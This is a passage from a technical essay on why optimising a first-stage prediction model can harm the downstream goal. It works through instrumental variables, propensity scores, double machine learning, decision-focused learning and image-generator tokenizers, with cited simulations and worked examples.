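If the problem is overfitting, capacity control seems the natural remedy. Angrist and Frandsen (2019), in *Machine Labor*, tested it on simulated data modelled on the census sample. They set the true effect to 0.1 and the bias of ordinary regression to 0.107. Two-stage least squares had a bias of 0.04 with 180 instruments and 0.061 with 1,530.

They then selected instruments with the *lasso*, a regression whose penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. When they chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, the lasso kept an average of 74 instruments from the set of 180 and 99 from the set of 1,530, and the bias hardly changed. A much stronger penalty, taken from a theoretical formula, kept about two instruments and cut the bias to around 0.015, but the estimates varied more.

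Split-sample and jackknife estimators that used every instrument had almost no bias. The same was true of limited-information maximum likelihood (LIML), an older method that fits both equations together. Choosing the instruments by cross-validated lasso raised LIML's bias to 0.022 in the smaller model and 0.048 in the larger.

Selection can introduce bias because the lasso keeps a useless instrument only if it happens to correlate with schooling in the sample. That chance correlation is with *v*, the part of schooling that ability affects, so the lasso tends to keep the useless instruments that add the most bias.

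The lasso works well in some cases. Angrist and Frandsen cite earlier simulations with 100 observations and 100 possible instruments, a few of which carried most of the information. In those simulations, the lasso-based method beat both two-stage least squares and LIML. In the census data, the information is spread thinly over many instruments, so no short list of them captures it.

More flexible first stages can do worse than no correction at all. Lennon, Rubin and Waddell (2025), in *Machine learning the first stage in 2SLS*, split the error into parts. Let *x̂* be predicted schooling and *e* = *x* − *x̂* the first-stage residual. Substituting *x* = *x̂* + *e* into the earnings equation gives *y* = β*x̂* + (β*e* + *u*), so the second-stage estimate is

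β̂ = β + [β Cov(*x̂*, *e*) + Cov(*x̂*, *u*)] / Var(*x̂*)

Linear regression always makes the first covariance zero in the sample, but penalised and tree-based methods generally do not. If a penalty halves every prediction, for example, the second stage needs a slope twice as steep to account for the same differences in earnings, so the estimated effect doubles. The second covariance measures how much of the confounded variation remains in the predictions. Dividing by Var(*x̂*) magnifies both covariances, and methods built for prediction are usually designed to reduce that variance.

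In simulations with a true effect of 1 and 100 instruments, Lennon and colleagues found that two-stage least squares overestimated the effect by 2.3% to 5.8%. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave estimates that were 32% to 56% too high, further from the truth than an ordinary regression that ignored the confounding. Neural networks did better when tuning produced a network with no hidden layers, which is a linear model.

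Five-fold cross-validation set the capacity of all these flexible models, but the final model learned from the whole sample, so its predictions for those same people contain some of their own noise. Lennon and colleagues deliberately tested this off-the-shelf practice and left out methods that predict each person's schooling from other people's data. They also put the predictions directly into the second stage. Using the predictions as an instrument for actual schooling instead removes the first covariance, but it requires every function of the original instruments to be a valid instrument.

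### When predicting the treatment well is a bad sign

If the records do include the confounders, as in the drug example, researchers can use a *propensity score*, the probability that a patient gets the treatment given the measured confounders. Patients with the same score have, on average, the same mix of confounders whether or not they took the drug, so comparing them is fair. The first-stage model estimates this score by predicting treatment.

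Many medical studies report this model's *c-statistic* as a sign of its quality. If each treated patient is paired with each untreated one, the c-statistic is the proportion of pairs in which the treated patient has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Brookhart, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2006), in *Variable Selection for Propensity Score Models*, tested whether a higher value means a better estimate. They simulated patients with three variables. X₁ affected both treatment and outcome, X₂ affected only the outcome, and X₃ affected only the treatment. The researchers generated 1,000 data sets of 500 patients, estimated the treatment effect with every combination of the three variables, and compared the results with the true effect of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale.

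| Variables in the propensity model | c-statistic | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.594 | 0.039 | 0.392 |
| X₃ | 0.76 | 0.734 | 0.046 | 0.585 |
| X₁ | 0.67 | −0.003 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.67 | −0.003 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| X₁ and X₃ | 0.82 | −0.007 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₃ | 0.82 | −0.006 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The best model had a c-statistic of only 0.67. Adding X₃ raised the c-statistic to 0.82 but also raised the variance of the estimate by about 40%. The increase was also about 40% with 2,500 patients, so a larger sample did not remove it. X₂ did not help predict treatment, but including it made the estimate more precise.

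The model with X₃ alone predicted treatment better than the model with X₁ alone, but its effect estimate was worse than the one with no adjustment. X₃ is an instrument, since it changes the treatment and has no other link with the outcome. The variation in treatment that comes from an instrument is unconfounded. Adjusting for the instrument removes that variation, so confounding accounts for more of what is left. Adjusting for the instruments also increases the bias in the invented schooling example, from 0.5/1.1 = 0.45 in the ordinary regression to 0.5/1 = 0.5.

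Adjusting for even a true confounder can make the effect estimate worse. In a second experiment, Brookhart and colleagues varied how strongly a single confounder affected treatment and outcome. With 500 patients, adjusting for a confounder that strongly predicted treatment but hardly affected the outcome could raise the mean squared error by more than 10%. With 2,500 patients, this happened over a much smaller range of confounder strengths, because the larger sample reduced the variance but not the bias from leaving the confounder out.

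*The role of the c-statistic in variable selection for propensity score models* (Westreich, Cole and colleagues, 2010) concludes that a high c-statistic is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling confounding. It is most clearly unnecessary in a randomised trial, where a coin toss decides who gets the drug. No model can then do better than about 0.5, yet there is no confounding to remove. A c-statistic of 1 means that every treated patient scores higher than every untreated one, so no patient has a counterpart in the other group to be compared with.

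This problem is mostly objective mismatch, unlike the many-instrument problem. X₃ affects treatment, so the improvement in prediction would persist on fresh data, and validation would favour keeping the variable. The remedy is to choose variables for their relation to the outcome. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* recommends choosing them from knowledge of the subject and leaving out those that affect only treatment. According to *Utility of automated data-adaptive propensity score method for confounding by indication*, one common automated algorithm takes a similar approach, ranking candidate variables by their association with both treatment and outcome and typically keeping the top 500.

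Selecting controls on the outcome alone has a different weakness, which Angrist and Frandsen encountered when they studied whether attending an elite American college raises earnings. They had 384 possible control variables. *Double selection* runs one lasso to predict treatment and another to predict the outcome, and keeps every variable that either one selects. The raw gap in earnings was 0.21 on a logarithmic scale. With double selection, the estimated effect of private college fell to about 0.04, with a standard error as large as the estimate.

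For attendance at a highly selective college, choosing controls by the outcome alone usually gave a significant effect of about 0.08, though one version that kept a single control gave 0.22. Choosing by treatment alone, with the same penalty, gave a standard error almost 50% larger than double selection did. Double selection keeps some variables like X₃, which reduces precision, but it is less likely to miss a confounder whose effect on the outcome is too weak for a penalised model to detect.

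### The bias that a penalty passes on

*Double machine learning* extends this idea from choosing variables to any method of prediction. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set it out in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). They start from the *partially linear model*, in which the treatment has a constant effect and the confounders can act in any way at all:

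*Y* = θ*D* + *g*(*X*) + *U*  and  *D* = *m*(*X*) + *V*

*Y* is the outcome, *D* the treatment, θ the effect of *D* on *Y*, and *X* the confounders. *U* and *V* are noise that *X* cannot predict, and *U* is also unrelated to *D*.

A natural approach is to estimate *g* with a machine-learning model *ĝ*, subtract it from the outcome, and regress the remainder on the treatment. Assume that *ĝ* comes from separate data, so overfitting plays no part. The estimate is

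θ̂ = mean of *D*(*Y* − *ĝ*(*X*)) / mean of *D*²

Substituting the model for *Y* gives its error:

θ̂ − θ = [mean of *DU* + mean of *D*(*g*(*X*) − *ĝ*(*X*))] / mean of *D*²

The first mean is sampling noise and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. In the second, *D* is *m*(*X*) + *V*. The *V* part averages out, leaving *m*(*X*)(*g*(*X*) − *ĝ*(*X*)). These terms do not average to zero if the model's errors are related to the chance of treatment, and a penalty tends to produce such errors.

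Suppose a confounder with a variance of 1 raises the treatment by 1 per unit and the outcome by only 0.03, and *U* and *V* also have a variance of 1. A penalised model may well drop the confounder, because doing so raises the squared prediction error by only 0.03² = 0.0009, less than 0.1% of the noise variance. But dropping it biases the estimated effect by 0.03 × 1/2 = 0.015. With 10,000 people, the estimate's standard error is about 0.007, so the bias is about twice the standard error.

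That penalty would score well in validation, which is used to find the setting that minimises the squared bias plus the variance of individual predictions. That setting accepts some bias to reduce variance. The effect estimate averages over thousands of people, so much of the variance cancels but the bias does not, and capacity control that works as intended for prediction makes the effect estimate worse. A weaker penalty than the one chosen by validation would usually suit this estimator better.

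### Orthogonal scores and cross-fitting

Double machine learning adds a second prediction model, *m̂*, for the treatment. Subtracting its predictions leaves the part of the treatment that the confounders do not explain, *V̂* = *D* − *m̂*(*X*). The new estimate is

θ̌ = mean of *V̂*(*Y* − *ĝ*(*X*)) / mean of *V̂D*

This has the form of an instrumental-variables estimate, with the unexplained part of the treatment as the instrument. Its error is the mean of *V̂*(*U* + *g* − *ĝ*) divided by the mean of *V̂D*. Because *V̂* = *V* + (*m* − *m̂*), the numerator expands into four terms:

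mean of *VU* + mean of *V*(*g* − *ĝ*) + mean of *U*(*m* − *m̂*) + mean of (*m* − *m̂*)(*g* − *ĝ*)

The first term is sampling noise. The next two have an expected value of zero if *ĝ* and *m̂* are fitted on other people's data, because *U* and *V* are unpredictable from *X*. The last term is a product of the two models' errors, and its size is at most the product of their root-mean-square errors. A small mistake in either model alone therefore has no first-order effect on the estimate. Statisticians call a formula with this property a *Neyman-orthogonal score*.

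The middle terms are the reason for *cross-fitting*. Without it, *ĝ* and *m̂* are fitted to some of the noise in the people they are applied to, so their errors correlate with *U* and *V* and the terms no longer average to zero. In the worst case, *m̂* reproduces everyone's treatment exactly, *V̂* is zero for everybody, and the effect cannot be estimated. In cross-fitting, the researcher divides the sample as in cross-validation, so that each person's predictions come from models trained on other people, and then combines the results. This extends the split-sample idea by using everyone's data in both stages.

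Suppose *n* = 10,000 and *U* and *V* both have a standard deviation of 1. The sampling noise of θ̌ is about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Machine-learning models usually converge more slowly than that. If their errors shrink in proportion to *n*^(−0.3), each is off by about 0.063. The resulting bias in the orthogonal estimate is at most the product of the two errors, 0.063 × 0.063 = 0.004, well below the noise. The bias in the naive estimate depends on one model's error, which is not multiplied by the other's. If *m*(*X*) also has a variance of 1, this bias can reach 0.063/2 = 0.032, more than four times the naive estimate's own sampling noise.

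With more data, the naive estimate's bias grows relative to its noise. With a million people, its worst-case bias falls to about 0.008, but its noise falls to 0.0007, so the bias is 11 times the noise. A confidence interval would be narrow and centered on the wrong value. For the orthogonal estimate, the product of the two models' errors falls to 0.00025, against noise of 0.001. This product shrinks faster than the noise as long as both errors shrink faster than *n*^(−1/4). At 10,000 people, that rate corresponds to an error of 0.1 in each model, which allows for mediocre predictions.

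*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) explains that orthogonal scores reduce the bias from regularisation, while cross-fitting reduces the bias from overfitting. Both are needed, because cross-fitting the naive estimate would not remove its bias of 0.032, and an orthogonal score would still fail if the model memorised its training data.

The guarantee also depends on the rest of the model being right. If *X* lacks an important confounder, then *U* is related to the treatment and better predictions cannot help. Angrist and Frandsen found another problem when they used random forests to adjust for control variables in an instrumental-variables study of how having children affects mothers' employment. The study needed a first stage that was a sum of separate terms for the instruments and the controls. The forests did not produce one, and leftover functions of the controls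 acted as extra instruments that nobody had argued were valid. In the worst case, this produced statistically significant estimates that were meaningless.

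## Predicting costs, then optimising a decision

A delivery company might use a route finder like the one described earlier. Its first stage is a model that uses the weather and the hour to predict today's travel time on every road. The second stage is a *solver*, a program that finds the best decision for given costs, which here are the predicted times. Researchers call this pipeline *predict-then-optimise*. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) lists inventory control, pricing, matching and healthcare among the pipeline's other uses.

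If the company records travel times on all roads, it can work out afterwards how long any route would have taken on a given day. It can therefore calculate the primary measure and even train on it.

### Squared error and decision loss

Let *y* be the list of true road costs and *ŷ* the list of predictions. A decision *z* has a 1 for each road on the route and a 0 for every other road, so the route's true cost is the sum *y*·*z*. Write *z*(*ŷ*) for the route with the lowest predicted cost. The usual surrogate measure is the *squared error*, which adds up the squared mistakes over all roads:

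‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² = Σ (*ŷ*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)²

The primary measure is the *decision loss*, also called regret:

L(*ŷ*, *y*) = *y*·*z*(*ŷ*) − *y*·*z*(*y*)

The first term is the true cost of the chosen route, and the second is the cost of the best route. The model doesn't affect the second term, so average decision loss ranks models in the same order as the pipeline's average cost.

Suppose there are only two routes. The first is known to cost 1. The second costs 0.9, but the company has to predict that figure.

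| Predicted cost of second route | Error | Squared error | Route chosen | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | Second | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.008 | Second | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | First | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 16.8 | First | 0.1 |

If the prediction is 1.1, it is only 0.2 too high, but the driver takes the wrong route and loses 0.1. If it is 0.3, the error is three times as large, but the driver loses nothing, because the choice of route depends only on whether the prediction is above or below 1.

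In their survey *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) describe the same effect when someone must pick the most valuable items, up to a fixed number. They conclude that beyond a certain point, reducing the prediction error stops reducing the decision loss and sometimes increases it.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, trace the problem to squared error. Squared error gives every prediction equal weight, although only some can change the decision. It also penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, and does not account for how errors in different predictions combine.

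### Why the bound does not rank models

Prediction error does limit decision loss. Let *d* = *z*(*ŷ*) − *z*(*y*) be the difference between the chosen decision and the best one. Liu's proof splits the loss into two parts:

L(*ŷ*, *y*) = *y*·*d* = (*y* − *ŷ*)·*d* + *ŷ*·*d*

The last term is zero or negative, because *z*(*ŷ*) is the cheapest decision under the predicted costs. The other term is at most the length of *y* − *ŷ* times the length of *d*, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

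L(*ŷ*, *y*) ≤ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ × diam(*Z*)

where diam(*Z*), the *diameter* of the feasible set, is the largest distance between any two allowed decisions.

In the example, the two decisions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart. The loss from predicting 1.1 is therefore at most 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.28, and the loss from predicting 0.3 is at most 0.6 × 1.41 = 0.85. The actual losses are 0.1 and 0, so the prediction with the smaller bound has the larger loss. Upper bounds cannot rank two models, because each model's loss may lie anywhere between zero and its bound.

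The bound guarantees that decision loss disappears as prediction error approaches zero, so the two measures can conflict only when comparing imperfect models. Liu also proves that decision loss never falls as an error grows in a fixed direction. If one model's errors were an enlarged copy of another's, the model with lower squared error would therefore never make worse decisions, but in practice two models usually err in different directions.

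### Training on the decision

Researchers in this field call joint training *decision-focused learning*. It meets the same obstacle as training a speech recogniser through its transcript, because the decision loss provides no useful gradient. Moving the prediction from 5 to 4.9 leaves the loss at 0.1, and the loss changes only where the prediction crosses 1. (The share of wrong answers causes the same difficulty in training classifiers.)

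Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute. One approach allows fractional decisions during training, such as 60% of one route and 40% of another, and adds a small penalty that makes the best mixture shift gradually as the predictions change. Shah and colleagues instead learn the substitute. For each training example, they generate predictions close to the true values, calculate the decision loss of each, and fit a simple bowl-shaped function to the results. The learned substitutes gave better decisions than hand-designed ones in two of their three test problems. Both kinds of substitute are still surrogate measures, but they are much closer to the primary measure than squared error is.

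Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, compared training for accuracy with training for decisions on three problems. They trained two networks each way, one with a single layer and one that also had a hidden layer of 200 units. They also tested a random forest of 100 decision trees, which they could train only for accuracy because it cannot learn by gradients.

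In the first problem, an advertiser chooses *k* of 100 channels to reach as many of 500 customers as possible. If θ_uv is the probability that channel *u* reaches customer *v*, a set of channels *A* reaches on average

Σ over *v* of [1 − Π over *u* in *A* of (1 − θ_uv)]

customers. The model has to predict θ from features of each channel, which the researchers made by passing the true probabilities through a random neural network.

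The second problem uses scientific papers in two groups of 50. The model uses the words in the papers to predict which ones are linked by a citation, and the solver pairs them up to include as many links as possible. In the third, the model predicts each film's cast from viewers' ratings alone, and the solver picks *k* films that together feature as many of 500 actors as possible.

The table gives averages over 30 random divisions into training and test data, with *k* = 10 in the first and third problems. Cross-entropy is average log loss, so lower is better.

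| Method | Squared error, advertising (× 10⁻⁴) | Customers reached | Citation links matched | Cross-entropy, films | Actors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, trained on decisions | 86.7 | 72.6 | 2.50 | 1.053 | 29.8 |
| Two layers, trained on decisions | 171.2 | 67.6 | 6.15 | 1.004 | 26.3 |
| One layer, trained for accuracy | 5.0 | 45.6 | 2.99 | 0.703 | 8.4 |
| Two layers, trained for accuracy | 5.3 | 18.9 | 3.49 | 0.690 | 22.8 |
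| Random forest, trained for accuracy | 3.5 | 72.4 | 3.66 | 0.689 | 15.7 |
| Random decision | – | 18.9 | 2.45 | – | 16.2 |

In the advertising problem, the one-layer network trained for accuracy had about a seventeenth of the squared error of the one trained on decisions, but it reached 45.6 customers, compared with 72.6 for the decision-trained network. Wilder and colleagues found that the accuracy-trained network predicted small values almost everywhere and missed nearly all the real connections. Its squared error was still low because most channels have little chance of reaching most customers.

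The decision-trained network's predictions were far from the true probabilities. Adding up a channel's probabilities over all customers gives a rough measure of its value. For most channels the true total was below 1, but the network's total was at least 13 for every channel. Even so, its totals were strongly correlated with the true ones (*r*² = 0.94), and the solver's choice of the ten best channels depends mainly on how the channels compare with each other.

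The random forest had the lowest squared error and reached 72.4 customers, almost exactly as many as the best decision-trained network. The features in this artificial problem contained enough information to predict the probabilities almost perfectly, so training on decisions brought no further benefit. Among the three accuracy-trained models, lower squared error went with better decisions, but the size of the difference in error was a poor guide to the difference in decision quality. The two-layer network had only 6% more error than the one-layer network but did no better than choosing channels at random.

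The other two problems use real data in which the features cannot determine the answer. In the matching problem, the two-layer network trained on decisions found 68% more links than the random forest, the next best method. The same network trained for accuracy had a better cross-entropy but found far fewer links. Training on decisions did not help the one-layer network, which found about as many links as random pairing. It was probably too simple for the task either way.

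In the film problem, the random forest had the lowest cross-entropy but covered no more actors than a random selection. The accuracy-trained one-layer network covered only about half as many as a random selection. On cross-entropy, the accuracy-trained models were hardly better than a model that gave every possible film-and-actor pair a probability of one half, which would score 0.693. The best pipeline also did not have the highest c-statistic, which measures only how well a model ranks the pairs. The two-layer network trained for accuracy had the highest, at 0.67. The one-layer network trained on decisions scored 0.59 but covered 31% more actors.

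### When perfect averages lead to bad decisions

A route's cost is the sum of its road costs, so its average cost is the sum of their averages. A solver given the exact average cost of each road for the current weather and hour will therefore choose the best route possible with that information. This doesn't hold when the decision depends on more than the averages.

Cameron and colleagues study costs that multiply two predicted quantities, such as the number of orders and the delivery cost per order. Suppose a site has either 0 or 2 orders a day, with equal probability, and its delivery cost per order is 2 on days without orders and 0 on days with them. Both quantities average 1, so a two-stage system predicts a cost of 1 × 1 = 1, but the true cost is always 0. If another site costs a fixed 0.5, the solver will choose that one, which raises the true cost from 0 to 0.5.

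If the company makes *d* such choices and also has an unavoidable cost of 1, the two-stage plan costs 1 + 0.5*d* and the best plan costs 1. With ten choices, the two-stage plan costs six times as much as the best plan, and the ratio grows without limit as *d* increases. Cameron and colleagues prove the general result with a construction of this kind. Capacity control can't help, because the first stage already predicts both averages perfectly.

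Their simulation of a more ordinary case had 20 customers and 20 possible sites for a depot. Bad weather could raise both demand and the travel times to half the sites. When demand and travel time rose together, the two-stage system underestimated the demand-weighted travel time to those sites and tended to choose one of them. When they moved in opposite directions, it overestimated the travel time but usually still chose the right site. As in the two-route example, a wrong estimate made the result worse only when it changed the decision.

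In these simulations, joint training did as well as directly averaging the product of demand and travel time. If the builder has noticed the problem, predicting the product is often a simpler remedy than joint training. Another remedy is to add the weather as a feature, since two stages are optimal when the multiplied quantities are independent given the features. Cameron and colleagues found published systems for planning bus lines, ride-sharing and supply chains that multiply predictions in this way, and the papers describing them mention no such adjustments. The researchers could not obtain the raw data to check whether this had made the decisions worse.

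Deciding how much stock to order raises a similar problem, with only one quantity to predict. Suppose a shop pays 3 for each newspaper and loses 10 for each sale it misses because it has run out. The best order is the 70th percentile of demand, since (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7. The shop should train its model to predict that percentile, because average demand is generally the wrong number to order, however accurately the model predicts it. Liu notes that with several products, there may be no single forecast that leads to the best order, and the model may have to estimate the whole distribution of demand.

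### How a narrow model class creates a mismatch

When costs simply add up, the function with the lowest possible squared error also gives the best decisions. The two measures can therefore conflict only if training does not reach that function, perhaps because the model class does not contain it.

Suppose the first route always costs 1, and the second route's cost depends on the rain, which has four equally common levels, from 0 to 3. The second route costs 0.8 at levels 0, 1 and 2, but at level 3 it floods and costs 3.8. A builder with unlimited data fits the second route's cost by least squares, using polynomials of different degrees.

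| Model class | Lowest squared error in the class | Decision loss of that model | Lowest decision loss in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Straight line | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Cubic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cubic matches all four costs exactly, so it always leads to the right choice. The most accurate straight line is 0.2 + 0.9 × rain, which predicts 0.2, 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. The flood makes this line so steep that using it wrongly rules out the second route at levels 1 and 2. The line 0.3 + 0.3 × rain predicts 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 and leads to the right choice every time, even though its squared error of 1.77 is worse than the error from ignoring the rain altogether.

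The data in this example have no noise, so none of the loss comes from overfitting. Narrowing the class from cubics to straight lines created the conflict between the two measures. Capacity control can have this effect in practice. If the builder had only a few noisy records, the line might well score better in validation, because a cubic would fit too much of the noise. The line would then be the better predictor, but its remaining errors would be in places that affect the decision.

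The conflict between accuracy and decision quality does not grow steadily as the model class shrinks. Among constant models, the most accurate one also gives the best decisions, though they are poor. Liu's tutorial has a similar example with a single straight line. The least-squares fit has a much higher *R*², a standard measure of fit, but its predictions put the switch between routes at a feature value of about 4, when it should be about 1.

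### Why two stages can beat joint training

If the class does contain the true relationship, the comparison can reverse. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows this with a small example. A feature *x* is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the decision *z* can be any value in the same range. The cost is *Yz*, where *Y* equals *x* plus normal noise with variance σ². The best decision is *z* = 1 when *x* is negative and *z* = −1 when *x* is positive.

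The model class is *f*(*x*) = *x* − θ, and the true θ is 0. A nonzero θ gives the wrong decision only when *x* is between 0 and θ, and the average loss is θ²/2. Least squares estimates θ by averaging *x* − *Y* over all *n* observations. This estimate has variance σ²/*n*, so the expected loss of the two-stage method is σ²/(2*n*).

Joint training chooses the θ whose decisions would have had the lowest cost on the same data. Moving θ from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the decisions only for observations with *x* between those values, so only those observations affect the comparison. If no observation lies between two values of θ, both have the same cost, and joint training gives no reason to prefer either. Least squares, by contrast, uses the size of every *Y*, including those far from the switching point.

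In simulations with σ² = 1, Hu and colleagues increased the sample 64-fold, from 32 to 2,048 observations. The two-stage loss fell about 64-fold, roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, while the joint-training loss fell about 16-fold, roughly in proportion to *n*^(−2/3).

Their general result depends on how often the best decision is nearly tied with another. Suppose the probability that the gap in cost is smaller than δ shrinks at least as fast as δ^α. Apart from logarithmic factors, the guaranteed rates for a well-specified class of limited complexity are then

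two stages: *n*^(−(1+α)/2)  joint training: *n*^(−(1+α)/(2+α))

In the small example, α is 1, which gives the two rates seen in the simulations. If nothing is known about near-ties, α is 0 and both rates are 1/√*n*. That may be why earlier theory found no advantage for either method.

Hu and colleagues also tested both methods on a route-finding problem with 40 roads. Each road's average cost was a fifth-degree polynomial in five features. They tried a linear model with the right polynomial terms, a linear model with only the five raw features, and a kernel model, which can approximate almost any smooth curve. They penalised large coefficients in all three models and chose the strength of the penalty by validation. For joint training they used SPO+, a substitute for decision loss, because decision loss itself was too hard to minimise.

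With the right polynomial terms, the two-stage method made better decisions than joint training. With only the raw features, joint training was better, though its decisions were sometimes still poor. With the kernel model, the two-stage method was better again, and its loss approached zero as the sample grew, only slightly behind the model with the right terms. Penalties and validation did not remove the mismatch in the five-feature model, but a more flexible model class did, and it improved the decisions more than joint training had.

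SPO+ may have put joint training at some disadvantage in this experiment. Hu and colleagues point out that SPO+ is guaranteed to lead to the best decisions only when the class is well specified, and in that case they expect the two-stage method to do better anyway.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for smooth, non-linear costs in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. Their first stage estimates a whole probability distribution by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the model class includes the true distribution and the sample is large, the two-stage method is the better choice, because it is no more likely than joint training to lose more than any given amount.

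The reason is that a smooth cost is nearly flat around its minimum. With a single parameter whose true value is θ₀, the loss from using an estimate θ̂ is approximately

½ *H* (θ̂ − θ₀)²

where *H* measures how sharply the cost curves. Both methods have the same *H*, so the one with the more precise estimate makes better decisions. In large samples, maximum likelihood is as precise as any well-behaved estimator can be, a limit known as the Cramér–Rao bound.

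If the class is misspecified, no parameter value is correct and the loss generally does not go to zero. Maximum likelihood then finds the parameters that best describe the data, while joint training finds those that give the best decisions within the class. With enough data, joint training therefore does at least as well as the two-stage method, and usually better.

### How wrong the model has to be

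In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) analysed samples of limited size. They found that joint training has the advantage when the class is substantially wrong, but the two-stage method can still be better at avoiding large losses when the class is nearly right. This corrects the impression left by the 2023 result, which, taken literally, implies that the order of the two methods reverses as soon as the class is even slightly wrong. Since real models are always slightly wrong, that would make the case for two stages irrelevant in practice.

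In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared the misspecification with the sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If the misspecification is much smaller than the noise, the two-stage method is best. If it is much larger, joint training is better. When the two are of similar size, the two-stage method has lower variance and joint training has lower bias, so either can perform better.

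As a rough illustration, suppose a model's misspecification is 0.03 on a scale where the noise is 1/√*n*. With 100 observations the noise is 0.1, so the two-stage method is likely to do better. The noise falls to 0.03 at about 1,100 observations and to 0.01 at 10,000, where joint training probably does better. Someone who keeps the same model as data accumulate may therefore need to switch training methods. They could also widen the model class as the data allow, which reduces the misspecification.

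The kind of misspecification matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues identify kinds that have almost no effect on the decision compared with sampling noise. This is another reason a general test of predictive fit may be a poor guide to the quality of the decisions.

### The field in 2026

In June 2026, Liu described decision-focused learning as being at an early stage. Researchers have developed many ways to train on decisions, but most of the statistical theory covers single decisions with linear costs and known constraints. Non-linear costs, uncertain constraints and sequences of decisions remain largely open problems, although many real applications involve at least one of them. For linear problems, Liu agrees that joint training can do better when the model class is misspecified and tends to learn more slowly when it is well specified.

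Some recent work changes which data the builder collects rather than the training method. Gathering more data wherever predictions are most uncertain, a common strategy, can waste effort on cases where the decision is already clear. In the two-route example, suppose the predicted cost of the second route is 0.5 on dry days, give or take 0.3, and 0.95 on wet days, give or take 0.1. The dry-day prediction is less certain, but its whole range lies below 1, so more data would not change the route. On wet days the range runs from 0.85 to 1.05, so more data could change the decision.

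## Image compressors and the generators trained on them

In an image generator, the second stage is a neural network that learns from the first stage's output, unlike the solver in a route finder, which doesn't learn. The first stage can therefore become more accurate while its output becomes harder to learn from.

The first stage is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The *encoder* turns an image into a smaller set of numbers, the *code*, and the *decoder* turns the code back into an image. Engineers train the pair to make the decoded image match the original. They then freeze both networks, encode a large collection of images and train a generator on the codes. To make a new image, the generator produces a code and the decoder turns it into an image.

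A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. A typical encoder divides it into a 16 × 16 grid and describes each position with a list of numbers called *channels*. With 16 channels the code has 4,096 numbers, and with 64 channels it has 16,384. The number of channels therefore sets the capacity of the first stage.

*Diffusion* generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible code remains. *Autoregressive* generators build the code one item at a time, as a language model writes text. These items are usually *tokens*, entries from a fixed list called a *codebook*, and the first stage is then called a *tokenizer*. A larger codebook or more tokens per image lets the code hold more information.

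### One distance, two scores

Researchers score both stages with the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares two collections of images. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each collection:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². If that feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 across real images, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 across generated images, the FID is 1. The means match, so the whole score comes from the generated images varying too little.

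The surrogate measure is *rFID*, the distance between real images and the decoder's copies of them. The primary measure is *gFID*, the distance between real images and newly generated ones. If a generator reproduced the distribution of the codes perfectly, its images would be distributed like the copies, and gFID would roughly equal rFID. Reconstruction quality therefore sets an approximate limit on the quality of the whole pipeline, which is a good reason to improve reconstruction.

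FID is itself only a substitute for human judgement. *When Worse is Better* (Ramanujan, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) reports an FID of 1.78 for real validation photographs. The best recent generators score better, close to 1, but their images can hardly be more realistic than photographs, so small differences at that level may mean little.

### More channels, better copies, worse new images

Yao, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, trained autoencoders with 16, 32 and 64 channels on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then trained a small diffusion generator (about 0.1 billion parameters) and a large one (0.7 billion) on the codes from each autoencoder, for 80 passes through the data.

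| Channels | rFID | gFID, small generator | gFID, large generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.43 | 21.20 | 8.80 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 31.90 | 11.20 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 45.81 | 16.51 |

Going from 16 to 64 channels more than halved rFID, but it more than doubled the small generator's gFID and nearly doubled the large one's. Better reconstruction lowered the lowest achievable gFID by only about 0.25, while the small generator was more than 20 points above that floor.

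Yao and colleagues tried generators with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Larger generators handled the extra channels better, which narrowed the gap between 16 and 32 channels but did not close it.

Overfitting does not explain the better copies, because Ramanujan and colleagues calculate rFID on validation images that neither stage saw in training. When they enlarged the codebook from about 1,000 entries to 131,000, rFID on those images improved by 1.3 points, and two other measures of reconstruction also improved. But with a small training budget, generators trained on the larger codebook had a gFID 5 to 10 points worse.

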